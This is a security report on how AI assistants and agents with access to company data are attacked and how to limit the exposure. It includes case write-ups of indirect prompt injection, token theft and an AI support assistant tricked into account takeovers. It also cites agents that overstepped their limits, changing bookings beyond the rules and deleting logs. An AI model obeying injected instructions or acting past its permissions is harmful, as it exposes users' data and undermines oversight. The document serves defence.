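# Securing AI systems that have access to sensitive data: how they have been attacked and how to reduce the exposure

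## How AI systems come to hold sensitive data and why attackers want it

Companies now connect AI products to their email, documents, customer databases, source code and internal systems. Some are AI assistants, which use a language model to answer requests from data they have permission to read. Others are AI agents, which also take actions, such as sending messages, running code or changing records. This access makes both kinds useful at work and also worth attacking, because anyone who gains control of the AI system, its credentials or its supplier can get at the data it is connected to.

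Such products are now common at work. In a survey of 2,000 people published in January by the security company BlackFog (2026), 86% said they used AI tools for work at least once a week. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports data that the firm Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems. Of these organisations, 74% had at least one integration with Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and 67% had one with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Organisations with any agents had a median of seven, and about 44% of them had more than ten. Companies that pay for such monitoring may well use more AI than others, but the figures record what was running rather than what people remembered using.

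### Following one request

Suppose an account manager types "summarise what this client wrote last month" into an assistant. The language model works only on the text it receives with the request, so the assistant has to fetch the client's emails first. According to Microsoft, when a user enters a request in an app such as Word, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mail, chats and documents and adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged request to the language model and returns the model's answer to the app. A copy of the exchange stays in the user's chat history.

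The model's context is all the text it receives at one time: the developer's instructions, the manager's question and the retrieved emails. The client, an outsider, wrote part of it. Security people call such text untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider can write and the AI system may read.

Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, projects and customer accounts among Copilot's sources. For users with the add-on licence, this access is on by default. Copilot can retrieve only what the user has permission to open, which limits exposure, but only loosely in a company where people have permission to open far more than they ever do. A search will still return the contents of an old shared folder that an employee forgot about years ago.

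AI systems reach data in other companies' services through connectors, which let them read from those services or act in them. With the connectors that Anthropic offers, Claude can search files in Google Drive, send messages in Slack or create tasks in the project tracker Linear. Claude normally inherits the permissions of the person who connected the service, but a custom connector that runs on a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can, no matter which employee is asking. Administrators can also restrict a connector for the whole organisation, for instance by letting Claude search email but not send it.

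Most of Anthropic's connectors use OAuth, a standard for giving an outside application limited access to a service on a user's behalf (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). A later draft, IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She approves the printing service's request without sharing her password, and the service receives an access token, a string of characters that represents specific permissions for a set period. An employee who clicks "allow" can give an AI assistant access to a mailbox in the same way.

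An OAuth token is a digital key that lets one service use another on behalf of a person or company without their password. Its scope defines what the holder can read or do. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's connection to Google Drive requires read access to browse files and write access to update them, and that the customer's Google administrator can withhold approval for a scope. Tokens, passwords and access keys that open other systems are all called secrets. Someone who steals a token can usually use it just as the assistant does.

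The account manager's request produced only a summary. An agent could also have drafted a reply, sent it and updated the customer's record. Agents can also start work without a person asking. For example, OpenAI lets eligible users set up a task that runs when a new message arrives in Gmail. An outsider can then trigger the agent by sending a matching email, which also supplies part of what the agent reads.

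### What makes these systems attractive

An intruder who controls an AI assistant connected to a mailbox, the customer database and the company chat gets the data in all three, rather than just the mail, and can use the assistant's search function to find the interesting parts. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain point out that agents are "an attractive target" because they gather users' prompts, company documents and the keys to other services in one place.

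The permissions can also last for years. According to Markovic, an OAuth grant stays in force until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool, and an agent may keep its access after the person who built it moves to another job in the company.

The attacker also doesn't have to defeat the company's access controls, because many agents run on the credentials of the employee who created them. An agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database can reach whatever that manager can reach, and the database treats its requests as the manager's. The six agencies also warn about agents that have more access than any one user needs, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They want companies to apply least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for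 only as long as it needs it.

The text an AI system can search may also contain credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that 28% of secret-leak incidents occurred entirely outside code repositories, in Slack, Jira, Confluence and similar workplace tools. These leaks were 13% more likely to be rated critical than leaks inside code. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* explains that people share credentials with colleagues while fixing a problem, and the messages stay where they are. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. An assistant that can search the company chat can therefore find keys to systems that nobody connected it to.

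Finally, theft through an AI system can look like normal activity. Data that moves between an AI service and Google or Salesforce goes from cloud to cloud without crossing the company's own network, where its monitoring tools sit. Markovic quotes Nudge Security as saying that "your logs show the employee, not the agent". The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs show these changes and payments as routine actions by a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

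### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for them. The term dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

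Hardy thought the obvious fixes were poor. A rule against writing in other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and a rule protecting the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. He attributed the problem to the compiler having to serve "two masters". It held some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and had no way to mark which it was using for which task. His solution was the capability, an object that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. If the user has to supply a capability for the output file, a user with no right to the billing file can't make the compiler write to it.

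In 2026 attackers used the same weakness on a large scale against Meta, the owner of Instagram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method from a video that the hackers released. The attacker connected through a server near the target's home town, asked to reset the account's password and chose to chat with Meta's AI support assistant. He told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let him reset the password. The hackers defaced accounts including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Instructions spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, but the breach began on 17 April, according to Meta's filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026). The filing also states that Meta discovered the breach on 31 May and that it affected 20,225 people. Meta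 then disabled the tool and reset passwords, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026).

The system never checked that the email address belonged to the account. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) recounts that Meta said the assistant had behaved as designed and that a separate part of the system should have made this check. The essay argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. A chat message doesn't prove who typed it, so ordinary software outside the conversation has to establish who is asking and whether that person owns the account. Requiring an additional login code would also have helped, since the hackers said their method failed on accounts that required one.

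An ownership check works when the attacker doesn't own the account, but it does much less to protect an assistant that summarises a client's emails. The user is the authorised employee, so every identity check passes, and the hostile request arrives inside an email. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair a classic confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, but that a language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data and may never do so reliably. He advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the system's tools,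 and to limit those tools in ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model. He is more pessimistic than the Stack Overflow essay, which treats the Meta failure as an ordinary engineering gap, but both place the controls in ordinary software.

### Four ways in

An attacker who wants the data behind an AI system has four main routes to it.

- He can steal the tokens that an AI vendor holds for its customers. One vendor may hold keys to a great many companies, and in the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025 attackers used such tokens to take data from hundreds of them.
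- He can take over an employee's computer or account and use the AI tools open to that employee, which is how an internal AI tool came to figure in the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.
- He can plant instructions in an email, web page or document that the AI will read. This route needs no password and no account at the victim company. The Meta attackers typed their request openly into a chat instead of hiding it, but they too got their way by supplying text.
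- He can reach the store where an AI service keeps prompts, chat histories and uploaded files. These copies outlive the connection that produced them. OpenAI notes that disconnecting a Google account from ChatGPT does not delete existing chats or saved memories.

A defence against one of these routes may not protect against the others. For example, a filter that catches hidden instructions does not stop a thief who has a valid token, and revoking every token does not delete the stored chats.

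All four routes lead to an AI system that belongs to the victim or works on the victim's behalf. News about "AI attacks" often concerns attackers who use AI as their own tool instead. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes criminals and other hostile groups who use models to automate reconnaissance and develop attack software. A company can suffer such an attack without owning any AI, and it defends itself with ordinary network security. The two can overlap, since an attacker might use a model to write the email that misleads the victim's assistant. Even then, the victim's assistant holds the permissions, which is what matters for data security.

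### Attacks, demonstrations and accidents

Published cases differ in how much they can prove. In a real attack, someone uses a weakness against an actual victim, as happened at Meta. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack works on a product and usually tell its maker before they publish. For example, in April 2026 the security firm Capsule Security helped disclose a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Hidden instructions could make an agent send data to a place the attacker controlled, which is known as exfiltration. SC Media (2026) reports that Microsoft's patch closed that path but did not fix the underlying confused-deputy problem.

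An AI system can also cause harm by accident, without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an AI agent that a user had asked to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had not approved either step.

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, sometimes under conditions that the researchers chose, but not how often criminals use it. A real attack shows that it is possible in practice, but the fullest account often comes from the victim or its supplier, who have an interest in appearing competent. Accidents are useful evidence about permissions because they reveal what a system could already do.

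### How often data gets out

The most recent broad figures come from a survey that BlackFog published on 4 November 2026. It covered 400 IT security decision-makers at companies with more than 500 employees, half in Britain and half in the United States (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). Of these, 47% had seen sensitive data exposed through AI tools. Among respondents whose organisations had had an incident, 77% said that a company-approved tool was involved. If this second group is the same 47%, roughly 145 of the 400 respondents reported an incident involving an approved tool.

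BlackFog has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells software that detects and blocks leaks of company data through AI tools. SiliconANGLE's *BlackFog launches ADX Vision for macOS to curb shadow AI leaks* (2026) covered a version for Apple computers in June. Exposure is also a much broader category than theft. It can include an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot, and the published percentages do not separate such mistakes from attacks. Staff probably use approved tools more than unapproved ones, and companies connect them to more data, so more incidents would involve approved tools even if they were safer per hour of use. The 77% therefore does not show that approved tools are more dangerous, but it is evidence that drawing up a list of permitted tools does not solve the problem.

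Sensitive data also leaks through AI tools that employers haven't approved. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a 2025 survey in which three-quarters of the employees who used such tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information, most often employee data, customer data and internal documents. More than half of those employees said their managers knew and supported it. Security staff surveyed by the publisher O'Reilly worried more about colleagues leaking data through AI tools than about attackers using AI to write deceptive emails (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*).

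Official advice is stricter than common practice. The six agencies recommend never granting AI agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet in Nudge Security's data, Google Workspace, which holds companies' mail, calendars and files, was the service they most often connected to Anthropic's products and to OpenAI's.

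Coker (2026) reports in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* that 98% of the organisations in BlackFog's sample had a policy on AI use, but 35% had a written rule about what employees must not enter into prompts and no technical means of enforcing it. In the same sample, 56% said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls, as did 70% in technology and telecoms. While 62% could identify the users or departments that were sending data to AI tools, only 48% could produce any record of what types of data had been sent.

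## Listing what an AI system can reach and estimating what a breach would expose

Many companies have no record of what data goes to their AI tools, so they first need a list of every AI assistant and agent in use, including those that employees connected themselves. The list should also show each system's reachable data, which is everything an attacker could read by taking over the system or one of its accounts or tokens. Security staff can then see which systems have dangerous combinations of permissions and estimate how much data a single breach would expose.

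### Drawing up the list

A good place to start is the admin page in Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 or Salesforce that lists which outside applications hold OAuth tokens. It should include any AI tool that an employee connected by clicking "allow", but it won't include tools that get their access in other ways. For example, a programmer's coding agent may run on a laptop with the programmer's saved logins, and an agent that a sales manager built inside an approved product may appear only in that product's own settings. Some of these tools show up in expense claims. Asking each team will turn up more, and so will asking managers, who often know about the unapproved tools their staff use.

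For each system, the list should name a person who is responsible for it and record:

- whose identity it uses, which may be that of the employee who asks, that of the employee who built it, or an account of its own;
- what it can read, going by what its permissions allow and not by what it usually fetches;
- what outsiders can write into it, including text that reaches it through another system;
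- what it can send or change, including web requests and links in its answers as well as emails and edits to records;
- how long its tokens last, and who can revoke them.

The assistant that summarised a client's emails for an account manager uses the manager's identity and can read the whole mailbox, the customer database and every shared file the manager may open. Outsiders can get text into it through emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any message that a colleague pasted into a customer's record. In this example, it can't send mail but can show links, and its tokens last until someone revokes them. The employee who connected it would probably have described it as a tool for reading email, which omits its access to the customer database and shared files.

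Besides tokens, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts access keys for other services, SSH keys (which give access to remote computers) and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The blast radius is the damage that could follow if the agent malfunctions or someone takes it over. A coding agent on a laptop may be able to use every key stored on that machine even if it has no connectors.

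The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends that organisations keep a register of AI agents and verify it regularly. For each agent, the register should contain its unique identifier, owner and business purpose; the identities, accounts and credentials it uses; and the tools, permissions and data stores it can access. A company that adopts this register should also record two things it leaves out, what outsiders can write into the agent and how long its credentials last, because these determine whether a stranger can influence the agent and how long a thief can use a stolen token.

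A register also goes out of date as soon as someone connects a new tool. In guidance published through the Australian Signals Directorate in May, the six national agencies recommend comparing the register with the agents running and refusing access to any agent or key that is not on it. An unlisted agent then stops working, and its owner has to come forward. But a harmless, forgotten agent may stop in the middle of something important, so it is safer for a company to run the comparison for a while before it starts blocking.

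### Text that arrives with a payment

Text that outsiders can write is probably the easiest item on the list to get wrong, because much of it sits in fields that nobody thinks of as messages. The security company Blue41 demonstrated this in a test of the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe their company's test in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*.

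The researchers sent €0.02 to a customer's account with hidden instructions in the transfer description. They didn't need access to the customer's phone or password. When the customer later asked the assistant to show recent transactions, it fetched the records, including the description, and passed them to the language model. The model followed the instructions and produced a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app. Such a message could also refer to the customer's real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email can't do.

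Bunq already had filters meant to catch hostile instructions. They caught a crude attempt with high confidence, but a more careful one looked like ordinary transaction data when the filters examined it on its own. Vissers and Van hamme discussed possible remedies with the bank, including keeping unnecessary transaction fields away from the model, separating data from instructions, restricting links in answers and watching for unusual output. They and the bank then confirmed that the fixes worked against this attack.

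This was a controlled demonstration, and the account comes from the company that did the work. It includes no reports of criminal use or customer losses. But the same weakness can exist outside banking, because outsiders' text can also reach a model through support tickets, uploaded documents and notes in a customer database. Whoever fills in the list should therefore trace the text in each data source back to the person who typed it. The simplest remedy is to leave out any field the task doesn't need. This limits what the assistant can do, since it can't tell a customer what a payment was for if it never sees payment descriptions.

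### Two rules for spotting dangerous combinations

An organization can use the completed list to check each system for combinations of permissions that let an outsider steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies the best known combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Instructions hidden in the untrusted content can make the model fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, this attack fails, because the attacker can't give the instructions, finds no private data to take or has no way to receive it.

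Willison points out that a tool can pass data to an attacker by requesting a web page, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. A product its maker calls "read-only" may therefore still be able to send data out.

Companies can also assemble the trifecta without noticing, because its parts often come from different tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to AI systems, encourages users to combine tools from many sources. Two connectors that each passed a review can be dangerous when the same assistant has both, so the check has to cover the whole system. A single tool can also contain every part. GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone might file, open private code, and reveal that code through the changes it proposed. Willison also lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator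 in February 2025. He notes that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Vendors can't do that for combinations that customers assemble themselves.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published that October, builds on the trifecta and is a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

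- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally, where changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a database record.

An agent that needs all of them should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

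Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or require a person's approval before it writes to anyone who isn't already a trusted recipient. Another example is a research agent that browses the web freely but in an isolated browser with none of the user's logins. Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change partway through a session. The agent might browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

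The rules differ most over attacks that change something instead of stealing data. In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, which accepted text from strangers, had authority over accounts and could link a new email address to them. The trifecta fits this case poorly, because the attackers wanted control of the accounts and didn't need the assistant to send them private data. The Rule of Two, which Meta had published less than six months before the breach began, does cover it, and an ownership check would have been the "reliable means of validation" that the rule requires.

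They also differ over what to do when a task needs all three capabilities. Willison thinks the only safe course for people who combine tools themselves is to avoid the trifecta altogether. Meta permits the full combination under supervision, and critics have concentrated on that exception. Evoke Security (2025) calls human approval a solid step but objects that it "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly and that approval suits background tasks badly. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually do some of the supervising. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to detect these attacks. He considers a 95% success rate a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. An AI supervisor would have to catch far more than 95% of attacks before it could replace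 a person or a fixed limit.

Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how many uses of agents the trifecta restricts. He has a point, since companies want agents to work on customer emails, supplier documents and invoices. By contrast, mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed the rule as a hard boundary, after some AI companies had spent months suggesting they could fix prompt injection. Willison still describes the combination as "a nasty security hole" on his web page about the trifecta, which grew from 21 posts in January 2026 to 30 by September.

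Satisfying either rule does not prove that a system is safe. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe", but Meta says only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious consequence. The bunq demonstration makes that ranking hard to accept for a bank. An assistant that reads strangers' text and private account data can still deliver a convincing phishing message, even if it can only answer its own customer.

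Stolen tokens are a larger gap in these rules, because a thief with a valid token can query the customer database directly, without giving the model untrusted content or persuading it to send anything. An agent that satisfies both rules may still hold a token that opens every customer record in the company. Meta lists excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. The six agencies, writing through the Australian Signals Directorate, add that a thief who uses an agent's credentials bypasses the limits the developer placed on the agent's behaviour. The number of records a token opens therefore needs a separate estimate.

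### Estimating the loss from a stolen token

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says the damage an agent's failure can cause grows directly with the permissions its user has granted. A hypothetical example shows how to estimate that damage. A company with 500,000 customer records in its database gives an AI sales assistant to 200 employees, who each look after 2,500 customers with no overlap.

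A thief with one token can copy at most the number of records the token can reach, or the number it can read per hour multiplied by the hours it remains valid, whichever is smaller.

| Design | Lost with one stolen token | Lost with ten stolen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token shared by all staff | 500,000 records (100%) | There is only one to steal |
| A separate token for each employee, limited to that person's customers | 2,500 (0.5%) | 25,000 (5%) |
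| Separate tokens that expire after an hour and can read 500 records an hour | 500 (0.1%) | 5,000 (1%) |

The hourly limit and the short token lifetime are effective only together. With no limit on reading, a program could copy all 2,500 records well before the hour was up. If the token didn't expire, a thief could stay within the limit and still copy them all in five hours. Even with both restrictions, one theft of the shared token could expose 20% of the database, because that token serves all 200 employees and would need to read 100,000 records an hour to give each of them the same allowance.

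Separate tokens make each theft smaller but give thieves more tokens to steal. Suppose any token has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The company with the shared token then has a 1% chance of losing all 500,000 records, an average loss of 5,000 a year. With separate tokens, it should expect two thefts a year of 2,500 records each, which also averages 5,000. Separate tokens therefore replace a small chance of losing everything with small losses in most years. This is usually better, because a company can survive a small loss and learn from it, but the average loss falls only if a thief can also take fewer than 2,500 records with each token. With the hourly limit and one-hour tokens, the average loss drops to 1,000 records a year.

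The estimate depends on where the tokens are stored. If one supplier stores all 200 and a thief copies the whole store, the tokens together open all 500,000 records. With the time and reading limits, the loss would be at most 100,000. The loss can grow if the thief can obtain new tokens. Many services issue a refresh token, a longer-lived key that an application exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who also takes the refresh token can return every hour and will have all 2,500 of that employee's records after five hours. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends tying refresh tokens to the device that received them, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

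An attacker who hides instructions in an email doesn't need to hold an access token, because the assistant uses its current one each time it reads the message. A short token lifetime is then little help, but limits on which records the assistant can reach and how fast it can read them still apply. The customer database, or a gateway in front of it, has to enforce those limits, because the attacker's text could override a limit written in the assistant's instructions, such as a maximum of 500 records.

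Each limit makes the assistant less useful. If employees can reach only their own customers, they can't check whether a colleague already deals with a company, and someone has to arrange temporary access when a colleague is ill. The sales director needs figures for the whole country, and so must either get a much more powerful token or go without the assistant. At 500 records an hour, an employee who asks which of their 2,500 customers haven't ordered this year may wait five hours. The company can avoid much of that delay by counting in the database and returning only the result. One-hour tokens interrupt overnight jobs unless the company sets up automatic renewal, which also needs protection.

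The company can set better limits if it first measures normal use. If the busiest employee opens 60 records an hour, a limit of 100 an hour would cause little trouble and cut the loss from a stolen one-hour token to at most 100 records. A count of records doesn't show how sensitive they are. Few sales questions require bank details, and blocking the assistant from reading them might prevent more harm than halving the number of customers it can reach. If the token can also be used to change records, the company should separately estimate what a thief could alter or delete.

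### What national cyber agencies advise

National agencies now recommend most of the limits in this example. The newest detailed advice on permissions comes from the Australian Signals Directorate. Its September changes recommend short-lived credentials over permanent ones and advise against sharing credentials between applications. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of employees and other agents. The company can then tell from its logs whether the agent or the employee acted, and can shut down one agent without locking anyone out.

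If an agent has its own identity, someone must decide whose permissions apply when it works for an employee. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking both the user's permissions and a separate authorisation for the agent's task, and allowing only what both permit. The six agencies' guidance gives a hypothetical case that this would prevent. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, making it another confused deputy. Under the Australian recommendation, the deletion would fail because the insider has no right to delete logs. It would fail even for an administrator with that right, because installing updates doesn't require deleting logs.

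In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps relying on the old approval to open sensitive account functions. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommends checking each request as it arrives and using credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also recommends limiting how much of a system's resources an agent may use and banning agents from changing their own privileges.

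Britain's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models and agents took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much independence an agent needs. It wants credentials to expire as soon as is workable, and suggests that a proxy, a separate program, could add them to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. Turner reports that it also recommends blocking network access by default and opening only the connections a task requires. For an agent that reads private data and text from strangers, this removes most of the ways to send data out.

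The agencies do not entirely agree on how tightly companies should restrict agents. Read strictly, the six agencies' May advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out an agent with access to 500,000 customer records, whatever limits its tokens had. The NCSC, one of the six, accepts in its August advice that some agents will work in live systems with little supervision, and it matches the controls to the risk. Companies have already connected agents to their mail and customer data, so the August approach is more likely to change what they do. The May advice is still useful as a test: if nobody can show that a task needs sensitive data, the agent shouldn't have it. The most recent US advice covers how to respond when something goes wrong. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three agencies issued ten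 voluntary practices for this in October.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that only an authorised administrator be able to approve an OAuth connection to an outside application, and that the organisation log each approval and each use of the resulting tokens. This would stop an employee from giving a new AI tool access to a mailbox with one click. But employees would have to wait for approval, and some may paste the data into a chatbot instead, which no register would record. The directorate also recommends reviewing existing approvals at least every six months to remove unused applications and excessive permissions. A tool that an employee stops using the day after a review could therefore keep its access for almost six months.

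## Controlling the access given to outside AI vendors

When a company connects an outside AI product to its mail or customer database, the vendor usually keeps the OAuth token on its own servers. The company can limit which data the token can access, but it can't see how well the vendor protects the token. A vendor with hundreds of customers may hold tokens for all of them, so one break-in there can expose every customer's data.

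A stolen token also gets the thief past the login page. When an employee connects a tool, Google or Salesforce checks the employee's password, and perhaps a code from a phone, before it issues the token. The tool then sends the token with each request and doesn't have to log in again. Many services accept a token from anyone who sends it, so a company can require login codes from all its staff and still lose data this way. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, reports that such tokens keep working after the user changes the password and that companies rarely review them.

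Thieves have done this repeatedly since 2025. The attacks through Salesloft Drift and Context.ai are especially well documented because both victims and vendors published accounts.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave Drift access to these companies' Salesforce databases and, for some companies, to email and other services.

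The intrusion began months before the thefts. Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. From March to June 2025 an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing service, and took customers' OAuth tokens. Mandiant also found that the attacker had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, and had copied some. The attacker may have used those secrets to get into AWS, but Salesloft has not said so or explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

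From 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker then searched the exports for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, and they believe credentials were the main aim. Larsen, a Google analyst, said the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Google's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing, so it is an upper estimate of the known victims.

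Cloudflare, which provides network services for websites, published a timeline of how an attacker stole the text of its support cases (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce database on the evening of 12 August and spent the next two days working out what it contained, how support staff handled cases and how many requests Salesforce would allow. The attacker returned on 16 August to count the support cases and exported their text the next day in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the events from the remaining logs.

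Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support messages, but some do when they need help. Its staff searched the stolen text and found 104 keys to Cloudflare's own services. They replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse. The break-in at Salesloft had therefore also put its customers' customers at risk, many of whom had probably never heard of Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft said at the time that the attack had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce, so customers who had connected it only to other services could think they were safe for about a week. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected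 to Drift as stolen.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Context.ai, a small AI company, released AI Office Suite in June 2025. This consumer product had agents that built documents and spreadsheets and could act in the user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel was not a customer. However, at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions.

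The two companies' bulletins give this sequence:

1. In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer that it had identified as affected, and shut the systems down. It did not yet know that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens.
2. The attacker used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) says he took over the employee's Workspace account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account.
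3. He moved from there into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. He decrypted those that customers had not marked "sensitive".

Vercel disclosed the attack on 19 April, and Context.ai published its statement the same day. Context.ai had learned of the token theft from Vercel's information and its own further investigation. Vercel first found a limited group of affected customers and later a few more accounts. Together with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it checked the software packages it publishes and found that nobody had tampered with them. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

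Neither company has explained how the intruder first got into Context.ai. A malware infection is a plausible but unproven starting point. CyberScoop reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee searched for ways to cheat in the game Roblox. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) describes a link between the infection and the break-in as possible. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and names Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware.

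The claims of the people who tried to sell the data have less support. Someone claiming a connection to the criminal group ShinyHunters offered about 580 employee records, source code and internal tokens on a criminal forum. Known members of the group denied involvement. Trend Micro lists all this as unverified, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention it. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key, which he said he had stored only at Vercel. If he is right, at least one stolen key was in circulation nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs, but the only evidence is one person's report.

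### Why the sensitive variables appear to have held

Vercel said early on that it had no evidence that the attacker had read any values marked sensitive, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms security incident after attackers claim access to internal systems*. Vercel reportedly encrypts all values, whether or not they are marked sensitive, so encryption doesn't seem to be what set the sensitive ones apart. Trend Micro's analysis attributes this account to Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, and Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* agrees. But a table in the same analysis cites Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypted only the values marked sensitive.

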